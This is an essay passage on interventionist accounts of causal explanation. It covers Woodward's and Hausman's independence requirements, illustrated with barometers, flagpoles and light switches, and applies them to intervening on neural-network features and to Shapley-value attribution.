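# Interventionist causal explanation when the variables manipulated are correlated

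## Causal explanation by intervention, and what can be changed inside a neural network

Interventionism is an account of causation and causal explanation in the philosophy of science. On this account, changing a cause is a way of changing its effect. If the dose of a drug is a cause of recovery, then changing the dose, and nothing else that matters to recovery, should change how many patients recover. The philosopher James Woodward gave the account its best-known form in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out closely related mathematics. Daniel Hausman, another philosopher, adds the requirement that the factors an explanation cites must be able to vary independently of one another. Researchers who study neural networks now rely on the same ideas when they alter a network's internal numbers and observe the effect on its output.

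Older versions of the account tied causation to human action. For Peter Menzies and Huw Price, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. Woodward argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* that freedom is not enough, because a free agent might watch the air pressure and set a barometer to match. The barometer would then still agree with the weather without influencing it. Later versions replaced the free act with an intervention, which is a change to a variable X that affects an outcome Y, if at all, only through X, and that is unrelated to Y's other causes. A person, a machine or an accident can produce such a change.

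### Variables, graphs and equations

The barometer also serves to introduce the notation. A variable is anything that can take different values. Let Z be 1 when the air pressure is low and 0 when it is high. Let X be 1 when the barometer's needle points to "low" and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 when there is a storm. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so here one arrow runs from Z to X and another from Z to Y. No arrow joins X and Y. Structural equations add the form that each dependence takes:

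X = Z  
Y = Z

In each equation, the effect is on the left and its causes are on the right. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, which someone could disrupt without disrupting the other.

Now someone jams the needle at "low". We represent this by replacing X = Z with X = 1. The equation for the storm doesn't change, so the storm still depends only on the pressure. In the graph, the arrow into X is gone, and with it the only connection between the needle and the storm.

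Real needles and storms don't follow air pressure perfectly, and probabilities show the difference between observing and intervening more clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a case with the same structure, in which a potassium deficiency causes a woman both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Using its numbers, suppose that the pressure is low on 20% of days, that the needle drops with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on the rest, and that a storm has the same two probabilities. Then storms come on about 65% of the days when someone sees the needle at "low" and about 12% of the others. If someone sets the needle by hand, storms come on 26% of days wherever it points, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The results differ because the needle's position is evidence about the pressure only when nobody has set it. Pearl writes the probability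 of a storm when someone sees the needle at "low" as P(Y = 1 | X = 1), and the probability when someone sets it there as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

### What counts as a cause, and what counts as an intervention

Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, gives a short version of his definition of a cause, which he labels (M): X causes Y if and only if it is possible to intervene on X, and Y would change under some such intervention. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, because the definition concerns what would happen if someone did.

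The full version in the 2003 book, quoted at length in Baetu's *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, defines causes relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, with every other variable in the set held fixed at some value. X is a contributing cause if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X would change Y with every variable off that chain held fixed.

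A second small system shows what the holding fixed is for. Let X affect Y directly and also by way of a middle variable W:

W = aX + U  
Y = bX + cW + V

Here a, b and c are constants, and U and V stand for everything the model leaves out. Raising X by one unit and letting W respond changes Y by b + ac. If a = 1, b = 2 and c = −2, the direct effect of X on Y cancels its effect through W, so an experimenter who moved X alone would see no change in Y. If the experimenter also held W fixed, raising X by one unit would raise Y by 2.

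The same system shows why correlations cannot determine whether W causes Y. Substituting the equation for W into the equation for Y gives Y = (b + ac)X + (cU + V), and the rewritten system fits any body of observations exactly as well as the original. The two differ only in what they imply about interventions. In the original, an intervention on W changes Y by c for every unit, but the rewritten system, read causally, has no arrow from W to Y, so the same intervention leaves Y unchanged.

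A second definition, (IV), lays down what may count as an intervention. Call the intervening process I. It has to meet four conditions:

1. I causes X. Somebody's hand moves the needle.
2. I acts as a switch. At certain values of I, X stops depending on its other causes and depends on I alone, as a jammed needle no longer follows the pressure.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X. I may not cause Y directly, or cause any other cause of Y, apart from the steps that lie between I and X or between X and Y. An experimenter breaks this condition by giving patients a useless drug if the act of giving it lifts their spirits and speeds recovery.
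4. I is statistically independent of any variable that causes Y along a path that avoids X: the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. The experimenter who checks the pressure before setting the needle breaks this condition, and one who tosses a coin does not.

These conditions use causal terms, so they can't define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but replies that checking them requires knowledge of other causal relations, such as any between I and Y, and not of whether X causes Y, which the experiment is meant to test. That seems right, and it matches how people learn from experiments.

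Nearly all the later difficulties come from two conditions in the definitions. (M) requires other variables to be held fixed, and (IV) rules out any route from the intervention to the outcome that bypasses the target. Both assume that X can be changed without changing related variables. This is sometimes impossible, for example when X supervenes on other variables in the set, meaning that it cannot change unless they do. Baetu treats a failure of either condition as confounding, since a variable other than X may then be responsible for the difference in outcome. He also takes up Woodward's remark that ruling out other routes involves assumptions about which variables count as possible confounders. An experimenter therefore has to identify the possible confounders before she can say whether she has intervened on X.

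### Hard interventions, soft interventions and the do-operator

The switch condition describes a hard intervention, one that cuts the target off from its usual causes. A soft intervention adds an influence while leaving the usual causes in place. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, define both by how they change one term in the joint probability distribution. Without an intervention, the term for X is P(X | parents of X), where the parents are X's direct causes in the graph. A hard intervention replaces this term with P(X | I), where I is the intervention variable, and a soft one replaces it with P(X | parents of X, I). Assigning treatment by coin toss in a drug trial is a hard intervention. Giving each subject an extra $10,000 a year is a soft intervention on income, which still depends on education and family background. Eberhardt and Scheines cite an argument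 by the philosopher John Campbell that mental states allow only soft interventions, since a belief that no longer depended on a person's other beliefs and experiences might hardly be hers.

Hard interventions remove any correlation that a hidden common cause produces between the target and the outcome, but they also prevent the experimenter from learning about the target's own causes. Soft interventions preserve the causal structure but leave the hidden correlation in place. For N variables with no hidden common causes and no feedback, Eberhardt and Scheines prove that a single experiment with simultaneous soft interventions is enough to recover the whole causal graph, while the bound for hard interventions is log₂(N) + 1 experiments. Both results assume that the experimenter can manipulate the variables independently of one another. Eberhardt and Scheines say in a footnote that the results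 do not hold in general when one manipulation moves two variables together.

Pearl's do-operator replaces an equation, as in the example of the jammed needle, and Pearl sets no condition on what sort of process might do the replacing. Woodward, by contrast, requires that whatever sets X work through a relation distinct from the relation between X and Y. Where no such process is possible, he explains, there is no intervention on X with respect to Y.

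The difference matters when one tries to infer causal direction from an equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of the equation that links the moon's gravitational force to the tides. One can put in a different force and calculate different tides, or put in different tides and calculate a different force, yet nobody concludes that the tides cause the moon's pull. Interventions distinguish the two directions, because some intervention on the moon's pull would change the tides, but no intervention on the tides would change the pull.

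Some think the extra condition is unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger holds that imagining X set to a new value by a small miracle works as well or better. A follower of Pearl could add that structural equations already have a direction, with the effect on the left, but that direction comes from whoever wrote the equations, not from the act of setting a value.

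### Explaining an outcome

On this view, we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on, so that we can work out what would have happened had things been different. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation Invariance Intervention*, gives the textbook example of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The physicist divides the wire into short segments, treats each as a point charge and adds up their contributions. The sum is proportional to the charge per unit length and inversely proportional to the distance from the wire. From this derivation, we can work out that the field would have been twice as strong with twice the charge, or half as strong at twice the distance.

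A formula can give the right value for a quantity without explaining it. A flagpole of height H, with the sun at angle A above the horizon, casts a shadow of length S = H / tan A. At 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and cutting the pole in half would halve the shadow. The formula also gives the height from the shadow and the angle, but this does not explain the height, because changing the shadow does not change the pole. Height and angle also meet Hausman's requirement, since either can vary while the other stays fixed.

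Philosophers in this tradition compare explanations by how many "w-questions", or what-if-things-had-been-different questions, each one enables someone to answer. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that descriptions in terms of tiny parts include more of what an outcome depends on, so high-level explanations look worse by this measure, even though scientists often prefer them. She reads Woodward's later papers as suggesting a more favorable view of high-level explanations.

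### The same operations inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using fixed weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on a new list. The numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input are its activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats such a network, unmodified, as a causal model, with the activations as variables and the calculation behind each one as its structural equation. The paper notes that, in one sense, everyone already knows all the low-level causal facts about the network. Franklin-Hall's tension returns in an extreme form, because no human can follow the description that covers every w-question.

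Woodward's conditions are easy to meet for a single activation. A researcher runs the network on an input, then runs it again on the same input and overwrites one number. The new value doesn't depend on the earlier layers, affects the output only through that activation, and can be chosen independently of the input. Every other activation in the layer keeps its value. Experiments on living things are rarely this clean. Baetu notes that a system can serve as its own control only if it stays stable between measurements, and organisms change with time and treatment. A network with fixed weights stays the same between runs, so it meets this requirement. Geiger and colleagues say that researchers can manipulate a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy", in contrast to weather, brains and economies.

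Researchers mostly want to know about features, the properties they take a network to represent, rather than single activations. A feature is usually spread over many activations, which also help represent other things. The common hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For example, a network that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews might have a layer with just two activations, and the candidate direction for "the reviewer liked the food" might be (0.6, 0.8). If the activations on some review are (5, 0), their projection on this direction is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. This number, the readout, serves as the measured value of the feature.

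Researchers have three common ways of changing a feature inside a neural network. They can remove it (ablation), add to it (steering), or replace its value in one run with its value from another (patching).

| Operation | What the researcher does | Activations | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the run alone | (5, 0) | 3 |
| Ablation | Subtracts the whole component along the direction | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
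| Steering | Adds 2 units along the direction | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Patching | Gives the readout the value 6 that it had on another review | (6.8, 2.4) | 6 |

The simplest form of patching copies an activation, or a whole layer, from one run to another; the version in the table copies only the readout. Patching is also the basis of interchange interventions, which test whether part of a network plays the role of a variable in a simpler causal model. Ablation and patching are hard interventions on the readout because its new value no longer depends on the review the network is processing. Steering is a soft intervention because, like the $10,000 supplement, it adds a fixed amount to what would have been there anyway, in this case the value the network computes.

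None of the three is an ordinary hard intervention on the two activations, because each activation's new value still depends on what the network computed. Geiger and colleagues therefore widen the definition of an intervention to cover operations that turn an old mechanism into a new one, which they call interventionals. They show that certain well-behaved families of interventionals amount to hard interventions on a translated set of variables. In the example, these variables would be the position along the direction and the position at right angles to it. The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish that the position along the direction is the network's representation of liking the food.

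Suppose the researcher steers the readout from 3 to 5 and the predicted rating goes from three stars to four. In ordinary reviews, that readout rarely rises alone. People who liked the food also tend to be warmer about the staff and complain less about the bill. The network may have directions for those things too, with readouts that normally rise and fall with this one. Steering changed both activations, so it may also have changed any other feature that later layers compute from them. Or it may have left those features unchanged and produced a combination that no real review would produce. The researcher changed the feature, at least as she measures it, and the output changed, but it is unclear what she has explained.

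## Hausman's requirement of independent variability

Hausman came to his requirement through formulas that can be solved for more than one variable. By Ohm's law, the current in a circuit equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so a 12-volt battery and a resistance of 4 ohms give a current of 3 amperes. Someone who knows the voltage and the current can also calculate the resistance, since 12 / 3 = 4. In *Causal and Explanatory Asymmetry* (1982), Hausman asks why only the calculation of the current is an explanation.

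Both calculations roughly fit the philosopher Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, in which we explain a fact by deducing it from laws of nature and other facts. According to Woodward, Hempel accepted that both therefore count as explanations, and treated the preference for one direction as pragmatic, a matter of what people happen to find natural or illuminating.

Hausman starts from a different diagnosis, which he calls plausible, that explanation runs in the direction of causation. The resistance influences the current but not vice versa, at least "as a first approximation" (a current heats the wire, which usually raises its resistance a little). But this leaves open why it should matter to explanation that one of the two deductions starts from the causes, when both use the same law and are equally certain.

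### Two theses and a conclusion

In *Linking Causal and Explanatory Asymmetry*, Hausman (1993) argues that statements about effects, unlike statements about causes, are not "independently variable", and that "independent variability among purportedly explanatory factors is a necessary condition on scientific explanations". He also published *Why don't effects explain their causes?* that year.

The argument from these theses to the conclusion can be reconstructed in four steps:

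1. An effect usually has several causes, so nobody can deduce one of them from the effect alone. The deduction has to cite the effect together with its other causes.
2. The effect depends on those other causes, so it does not vary independently of them.
3. The factors cited in an explanation must vary independently of one another.
4. So the deduction of a cause from its effect is not an explanation.

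The flagpole illustrates this. Its shadow has length S = H / tan A, where H is the pole's height and A is the sun's angle above the horizon. A ten-metre pole casts a shadow of 10 m when the sun is at 45 degrees, about 17.3 m at 30 degrees and about 27.5 m at 20 degrees. To deduce the height from the shadow's length we also need the angle, and the length and angle change together all afternoon. Woodward describes them as appearing "tuned" to each other, because they always change so that the calculated height stays at ten metres. Height and angle show no such pattern, since sawing a metre off the pole does not move the sun and the pole stays the same height as the sun goes down.

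Ohm's law works the same way. If we replace the 12-volt battery with a 24-volt one, the current rises from 3 to 6 amperes and the resistance stays at 4 ohms, so voltage varies independently of resistance but not of current.

Step 1 of the argument has a gap. If a barometer's needle depended only on the air pressure, we could deduce the pressure from the needle alone. This deduction would meet the requirement trivially, because it would involve only one factor, with nothing for it to vary independently of. In a real barometer, the needle's position also depends on whether the spring is worn or the needle is stuck, so the deduction needs a premise about the instrument's condition, and the needle's position is not independent of that condition. But to cover every case, Hausman needs a general claim that effects have more than one cause and that these causes are independent, which his theory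 of causation supplies.

The law in a deduction does not settle which factors are independently variable. Woodward gives the example of a gas that obeys PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, T absolute temperature, n the amount of gas and R a constant. If the gas is in a rigid container in a heat bath, the container fixes the volume and the bath fixes the temperature. Doubling the temperature doubles the pressure, and volume and temperature explain the pressure. If the gas is instead in a cylinder under a movable, weighted piston, the weight fixes the pressure. Doubling the temperature then doubles the volume, and pressure and temperature explain the volume.

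According to Woodward, Hausman and his co-authors concluded in 2013 that such a system "eludes causal representation", at least by a single graph. Woodward prefers to say that each apparatus needs its own graph. On either view, someone who knows only the gas law does not know which variables explain which others.

### Causal priority as a pattern of independence

Hausman's *Causal Asymmetries* (1998) bases a theory of causation on independence. It starts from a suggestion by the philosopher J. L. Mackie that causation has two components, causal connection and causal priority. Connection is symmetrical, so if a is connected to b, then b is connected to a. Priority gives causation its direction. On this analysis, a causes b if and only if a is causally connected to b and causally prior to it.

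Under the book's connection principle, two events are connected when they are distinct and either one causes the other or both are effects of a common cause (Hausman 1998, *Causation, Independence, and Causal Connection*). A separate "operationalizing assumption" is, roughly, that two events are connected if and only if events of their kinds are probabilistically dependent in the background circumstances.

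The mention of circumstances matters because a correlation can change with them. Eating acidic food is usually correlated with stomach pain, but Hausman notes that the correlation can reverse in people who have already swallowed an alkali. The overall correlation therefore depends on how many people have swallowed one, and Hausman does not want causal connection to depend on that number.

In *Causation and Independence*, Hausman says that causal priority "consists in" a contrast between the effects of a common cause, which are causally connected with each other, and the causes of a common effect, which are not. He calls this the independence theory of causal priority and traces the idea, which draws on work by Herbert Simon and Douglas Ehring, to early 1981.

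We can reconstruct an independence condition from this. If a causes b, then b has at least one other cause that is not causally connected to a. If a and b are connected only as effects of a common cause, then each has a cause that is not causally connected to the other.

This is enough to give causation a direction, provided that causation is transitive (if a causes b and b causes c, then a causes c). Suppose that a causes b. Then everything else connected to a is also connected to b:

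- A cause of a is a cause of b.
- Another effect of a shares the cause a with b.
- Anything that shares a cause with a shares that same cause with b.

If a causes b, everything else connected to a is also connected to b, but not everything connected to b is connected to a, because b has another cause that is unconnected to a. So if only one of the two shares all of the other's connections, it is the effect and the other is the cause. If each has a connection that the other lacks, they are effects of a common cause.

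Papineau's *Metaphysics over Methodology* gives an example in which private schooling and good exam results are correlated only because parental income affects both. A good night's sleep also affects exam results but has no connection with parental income. Everything connected to income is connected to results, but not the reverse, so income is the cause.

Sleep is connected to results but not to schooling. Suppose also that some families live near a private school by chance, which affects schooling but not results. Then schooling and results each have a connection that the other lacks, so neither causes the other. Papineau, who wants to reduce causal direction to probabilities, restates Hausman's basic requirement as the claim that any given effect has probabilistically independent causes. He agrees that this is enough to distinguish the three possibilities.

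In *Causation, Agency, and Independence*, Hausman (1997) argues that agency and manipulability theories are anthropomorphic, limited in scope and circular, and that his independence theory subsumes them. But there was less disagreement about explanation. Woodward (1997) described his conception of explanation as very similar in spirit to the one in Hausman's forthcoming book.

Woodward later objected to the claim that causal priority "consists in" a pattern among several causes, because an event without two independent causes would then have no causal direction. He thinks that it can have one, because C causes E if some intervention on C would change E, whether or not E has any other cause. Woodward seems right that the pattern of independence is a good guide to direction in many cases, but that direction doesn't depend on it. Hausman became modest about his theory. In an essay review, Hausman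 (2002) called several failed theories of causation "proud moments for philosophy", and suggested in a footnote that his own may have achieved as much.

This theory differs from the requirement on explanation, though the two are easily confused. In the *Introduction* to the book, Hausman lists the independence of causes and the direction of explanation as separate asymmetries, which he then tries to connect. In the reconstruction above, the theory of priority requires only that b have a cause unconnected to a, whereas the requirement on explanation applies to all the factors that an explanation cites. Someone could also accept the requirement and reject the theory, for example by holding, as Hume's followers do, that causes are prior because they come earlier.

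### A pole that rises as the sun sinks

Now replace the ordinary flagpole with a telescopic one. A sensor tracks the sun, and a motor raises the pole by a third of a metre for every degree that the sun sinks. At 45 degrees the pole is 10 m tall, and at 30 degrees it is 15 m tall. The formula gives these shadows:

| | Sun at 45 degrees | Sun at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Pole at 10 m** | 10 m | 17.3 m |
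| **Pole at 15 m** | 15 m | 26 m |

With the motor running, only the 10 m and 26 m shadows in this table occur. The pole's height and the sun's angle are then perfectly correlated, yet both still seem to explain why the shadow grew from 10 m to 26 m. The shadow would have reached only 17.3 m if the pole had stayed at 10 m, and only 15 m if the pole had risen but the sun had stayed where it was.

Whether this case breaks Hausman's requirement depends on what "independently variable" means. There are at least three candidates:

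- **The statistical reading:** the factors are statistically independent of one another.
- **The causal reading:** the factors are not causally connected, so none causes another and no two share a cause.
- **The separate-change reading:** it is possible to change each factor without changing the others.

Each reading has some basis in the texts. The independence theory itself is about causal connection, but the operationalizing assumption links causal connection to probabilities, and Papineau's restatement is statistical. Hausman's title, *Causation, Explanation, and Independent Alterability*, fits separate change better, since to alter something is to change it. A title can't settle what the requirement means, so it is better to ask which reading gives the right results.

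The statistical reading fails on the telescopic pole, since it would stop height and angle from jointly explaining the shadow. It would also make the explanation depend on whether someone had switched the motor on. Height and angle would explain a 17.3 m shadow with the motor off but not a 26 m shadow with it on, although the light travels past the top of the pole in the same way in both cases. This problem is not confined to unusual devices, since, as Papineau notes, different causes of a common effect are generally, but not always, uncorrelated.

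The statistical reading can also lead us to accept the wrong explanation. Suppose the motor has a dial for the shadow's length, and sets the pole's height from the dial and the sun's angle. With the dial at 10 m, the pole is 10 m high at 45 degrees and about 5.8 m high at 30 degrees. If someone turns the dial at random through the day, the shadow's length is statistically independent of the angle, and the height is correlated with both. On the statistical reading, shadow and angle would then pass as an explanation of the height, while height and angle would fail as an explanation of the shadow. This is backwards, because shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on part of it would not move the pole.

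Here the dial setting and the angle explain the height. Woodward says much the same about Bas van Fraassen's case of someone who makes a pole to cast a shadow of a chosen length. The maker's intention, not the shadow, causes the height. Woodward's own use of statistical independence avoids the dial case because he applies it only where the analyst can already rule out extra causal links of this sort. Elliott and Lange (2021), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, object more generally that statistical independence may be evidence of causal and explanatory direction but does not determine that direction. The dial case gives this some support, since the statistics suggest the wrong direction while the actual direction stays the same.

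The causal reading does better with the dial. The angle affects the shadow both directly and through the height, and these two effects happen to cancel. Shadow and angle are therefore statistically independent but still causally connected, so this reading correctly rules out using them to explain the height.

But the requirement also excludes height and angle on the original telescopic pole, because the sun's angle causes the height. A defender could reply that the explanation should cite factors further back, such as the angle and the motor's rate. These are not connected, and together they determine the shadow. We can even use them to work out what would have happened with the motor off, since a rate of zero leaves the pole at 10 m and the shadow at 17.3 m.

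This reply has a drawback. When the sun is at 45 degrees, the pole is 10 m tall whatever the rate, so we can't use the new factors to work out that a 15 m pole would then have cast a 15 m shadow. We could add the starting height as a third factor, but then we would be describing the motor when the question was about the shadow. A visitor who sees a 15 m pole and a low sun can explain the 26 m shadow without knowing that there is a motor.

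The causal reading is also very strict if we apply it literally, because many pairs of factors share some remote cause. The wood in a flagpole, for example, grew in the light of the same sun that now casts the pole's shadow. Woodward points out that causes which interacted in the past are often statistically independent now, because later influences have removed the correlation. It would be odd if these shared origins ruled out an explanation.

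**The separate-change reading** gives the right result for the telescopic pole. We could disconnect the motor and crank the pole up by hand, or leave the pole alone and let the sun sink. Nobody needs to make either change, as long as both are possible.

As it stands, though, this reading is too weak to rule out explaining the ordinary pole's height by its shadow and the sun's angle, which the requirement was supposed to do. Any length of shadow is possible with any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, if the pole has the right height. We can change the shadow at a fixed angle by sawing the pole, and we can keep the shadow constant while the sun moves by adjusting the pole's height. So the shadow and the angle pass the test.

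To repair the reading, we have to add that the change must not come about by altering the outcome to be explained, and that the formula used in the explanation must still hold afterwards. Sawing the pole shortens the shadow by reducing the height, which the shadow was supposed to explain. Shining a lamp on the outer half of a 10 m shadow leaves the height unchanged but breaks the formula. With 5 m of shadow left and the sun at 45 degrees, the formula gives a height of 5 m, even though the pole is still 10 m tall.

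Hausman lists this sort of failure as a separate asymmetry, which he calls invariance. If we intervene on a cause and put its new value into the equation, we get the best prediction of the effect, but if we do the same with an effect, we get a wrong prediction of its cause. Height and angle pass the repaired test on both kinds of pole. We can change either one without using the shadow to do it, and the formula still gives the right shadow length.

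The drawback of the repaired reading is that it uses causal notions. Applying it requires knowing by what route a change reaches a variable and what would happen under an intervention, which presupposes the direction of causation. This matters if the aim is to show, from independence alone, why explanation has the direction it does.

Hausman considers whether anyone could fix the deductive-nomological model without such notions, and discusses David Sanford's definition of sufficiency. Roughly, A is sufficient for B in certain circumstances if A, the absence of B, those circumstances and the laws of nature cannot all hold. When the sun is at 45 degrees, a height of 10 m is sufficient for a shadow of 10 m. But the shadow is equally sufficient for the height, so sufficiency alone does not provide a direction.

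Relying on causal notions seems acceptable when deciding whether correlated factors can explain, since the interventionists' own definitions already use causal terms. It is harder to say what counts as possible. Disconnecting a motor is plainly possible, but some variables are linked by definition, so no tool could separate them. Woodward's condition of independent fixability rules out sets of such variables, because it requires that every variable can be set to any value whatever the values of the others.

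Variables can also be separately changeable even if no one has seen them change separately. With the motor running, the height in metres is always 25 − A/3, where A is the angle in degrees. The formula S = (25 − A/3) / tan A therefore fits every observation of the telescopic pole, although it has no term for height. Someone who had only watched the motor run, and knew no optics, could not tell from the measurements whether the height made a difference to the shadow. To find out, she would have to disconnect the motor and change the pole's height herself.

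## Statistical independence: correlated causes that can still be set separately

Most correlated causes usually change together, but not always, and we can change one without changing the other. This makes them easier to separate than the telescopic pole's height and the sun's angle.

Suppose a room has two wall switches and a lamp, and only the first switch controls the lamp. Each morning the caretaker tosses a coin and sets both switches on for heads and off for tails, except that on 10% of days he sets the second one the wrong way. Let X1 and X2 be 1 when the first and second switches are on and 0 when they are off, and let Y be 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Then Y = X1, and the switches agree on 90% of days.

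The lamp (Y) is on with probability 0.9 on days when the second switch (X2) is on, and 0.1 on days when the switch is off, so observing X2 shifts the probability of Y by 0.8. But if a visitor sets the second switch by tossing her own coin, the lamp is on half the time whether the switch is on or off, so setting X2 doesn't change the probability of Y.

She could also have learned this from the records. In 1,000 days, the switches disagree on about 100, and on each of those days the lamp follows the first switch. A stronger correlation would give her less evidence. If the switches agreed 99% of the time, they would disagree on only about ten days, which might not be enough if the lamp sometimes failed at random. In a linear regression on both switches, correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation coefficient. This factor is about 2.8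 at 90% agreement (r = 0.8) and about 25 at 99% (r = 0.98).

Now suppose both switches are connected and each adds one unit of brightness. On days when the first switch is on, the lamp is brighter by 1.8 units on average, with one unit coming from the first switch and 0.8 from the second, which is usually on too. Turning on the first switch by hand, while leaving the second to the caretaker, adds one unit. Both switches explain the brightness, and the correlation affects only how often each combination of settings occurs.

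### Woodward's two conditions

Woodward describes two kinds of independence that causal relationships usually display. Under the first, which he calls CSI, variables should be statistically independent if none of them causes another and no two of them share a cause. So if two variables are correlated, we should expect that one causes the other or that they share a cause. The switches satisfy this condition, because the caretaker's coin is a common cause of their positions.

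Under the second condition, VRI, the generalisation that links a cause to its effect should continue to hold as the cause's value changes, at least within some range. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, holds for many different masses and distances. Woodward adds that the changes in the cause have to come from something like an intervention. "The lamp matches the second switch on 90% of days" can hold for years while the caretaker sets the switches, but the match rate drops to 50% once the visitor takes over the second switch. "The lamp matches the first switch" holds whoever sets the switches.

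So correlated causes can meet the second condition. Woodward treats a correlation among the variables a model starts from as "unfinished business", a sign that the model has left out some causal relation. He recommends looking for other variables that are statistically independent. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023) give an example from physics in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*. A particle's position q and momentum p are generally independent, but q + p and q − p are not, which is one reason to prefer q and p.

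For the switches, we could replace X2 with a variable D for whether the caretaker made a mistake that day. X1 and D are statistically independent, and together they determine X2. But X2 and D are also independent, since mistakes are equally common whether the second switch ends up on or off. They also determine the lamp, which matches the second switch except on days with a mistake. Someone guided only by independence could therefore choose X2 and D and conclude that the second switch affects the lamp. She would discover her error when she set that switch by hand, because the lamp would no longer follow this rule. Woodward treats his advice as a defeasible guide to choosing variables, and this example suggests he is right.

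He also thinks that CSI is contingent and that it holds widely in our world, if not universally. Weinberger and colleagues suggest some physical reasons why so many things are uncorrelated. Ordinary objects are electrically neutral, their gravitational pull on one another is tiny compared with the Earth's, and collisions soon remove any correlation between two molecules in a gas. The independence only has to hold closely enough for the purpose. For example, an agronomist can treat rainfall as independent of crop growth over five years, even if farming affects the climate in the long run.

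Setting correlated causes separately still requires an intervention that, like the visitor's coin, is independent of the outcome's other causes. Woodward considers the extreme alternative, superdeterminism, in which a hidden common cause always fixes both what an experimenter chooses to do and the outcome she observes, so every experiment would be confounded.

### Elliott and Lange's objection

If CSI is contingent, it is hard to see how it could give causation its direction. Elliott and Lange argue this with two cases. In the first, someone blows up various flagpoles during a day, and the heights of the poles we observe happen to correlate with the angle of the sun. The poles and the sun still cause the shadows.

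The second case is an imaginary world with two kinds of particle, p-ons and q-ons. Every ten seconds, a p-on may come into existence at one place and a q-on at another. Separate laws give the chance of each, and the two chances vary from one interval to the next but are correlated. Neither particle causes the other and they have no common cause, so CSI fails. Yet each particle seems to affect its neighbours in the usual way. Elliott and Lange add that what would happen under interventions also seems unaffected.

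Woodward (2022), in *Responses*, answers the first case by distinguishing probabilities from frequencies. Statistical independence concerns probabilities, so independent coins can still produce a long run of matching tosses, and independent heights and angles can happen to line up on a particular day. Woodward says that if the heights and angles really were dependent in probability, he would not understand why anyone called the correlation a coincidence. He adds that a principle can be useful for inference wherever it is true, even if it is not true in every possible world.

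He doubts that we can judge the second case. On his view, people developed causal thinking in a world where principles like CSI mostly hold, and that thinking may not yield definite answers about worlds where those principles systematically fail. He adds that if imagining a world were enough, someone could reject interventionism by imagining one in which Y changes by sheer coincidence whenever anyone intervenes on X.

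A defender of CSI could also question whether the particles violate it. Suppose that both chances are 0.9 in half of the intervals and 0.1 in the other half. Over all intervals, the particles both appear or both fail to appear 82% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent. But within the intervals where both chances are 0.9, the appearance of a p-on may be independent of the appearance of a q-on. The correlation would then come from pooling intervals with different chances. Elliott and Lange could reply by stipulating that the particles are correlated within each interval too.

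Their objection seems strong against the claim that causal direction depends on statistical independence. It is weaker against Woodward, who says he isn't offering an account of what causal direction consists in and that one may be able to infer the direction another way when CSI doesn't apply. *The Statistical Nature of Causation* (Papineau 2022) is more vulnerable to it, because it reduces causation to systems of equations whose outside influences are probabilistically independent. Both sides can accept that two correlated causes may each make a difference to an effect.

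### Combinations that never occur

Now suppose that the caretaker stops making mistakes, so the switches always agree. The records then contain only two combinations, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and at least three formulas for the lamp's brightness fit them perfectly:

| Switches (x1, x2) | Brightness = x1 | Brightness = x2 | Brightness = (x1 + x2) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
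| (1, 0), never occurs | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1), never occurs | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

As with the telescopic pole, only changing one switch on its own would show which formula is right.

The data also don't determine which formula a machine-learning model learns when it is trained to predict the brightness from the two switches. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights learns the average, because the two inputs are identical in every example and their weights receive identical updates. A decision tree would split on one switch and ignore the other. We can still enter (1, 0) into the trained model, but the result shows how the model works rather than how the lamp is wired.

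### Dividing the credit between correlated inputs

Researchers often explain a model's output by dividing the credit for it among the inputs. A popular way to do this uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. The inputs join one at a time, each gets credit for how much the expected output changes when it joins, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders of joining. With two inputs, the credit for the first is

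φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

Here v(1) is the expected output when only the first input is present, and the other terms work the same way. The model can't run on one input alone, so something has to fill in the missing one. There are two main options:

- **Setting:** fix the first input and draw the second from its overall distribution, ignoring the correlation.
- **Conditioning:** draw the second input only from cases in which the first has the value in question.

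For the model f = x1 and the input (1, 1), when the two inputs always agree, the average output is 1/2 and the actual output is 1, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the inputs. With setting, v(1) = 1 and v(2) = 1/2, because fixing the second input does not affect the first. The first input therefore gets ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 1/2 and the second gets 0. With conditioning, v(2) is also 1, because the first input is always 1 when the second is. Each input then gets ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 1/4.

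The same calculation for all three models, and for conditioning when the switches agree only 90% of the time, gives these credits for the first and second inputs:

| Model | Setting | Conditioning, 90% agreement | Conditioning, perfect agreement |
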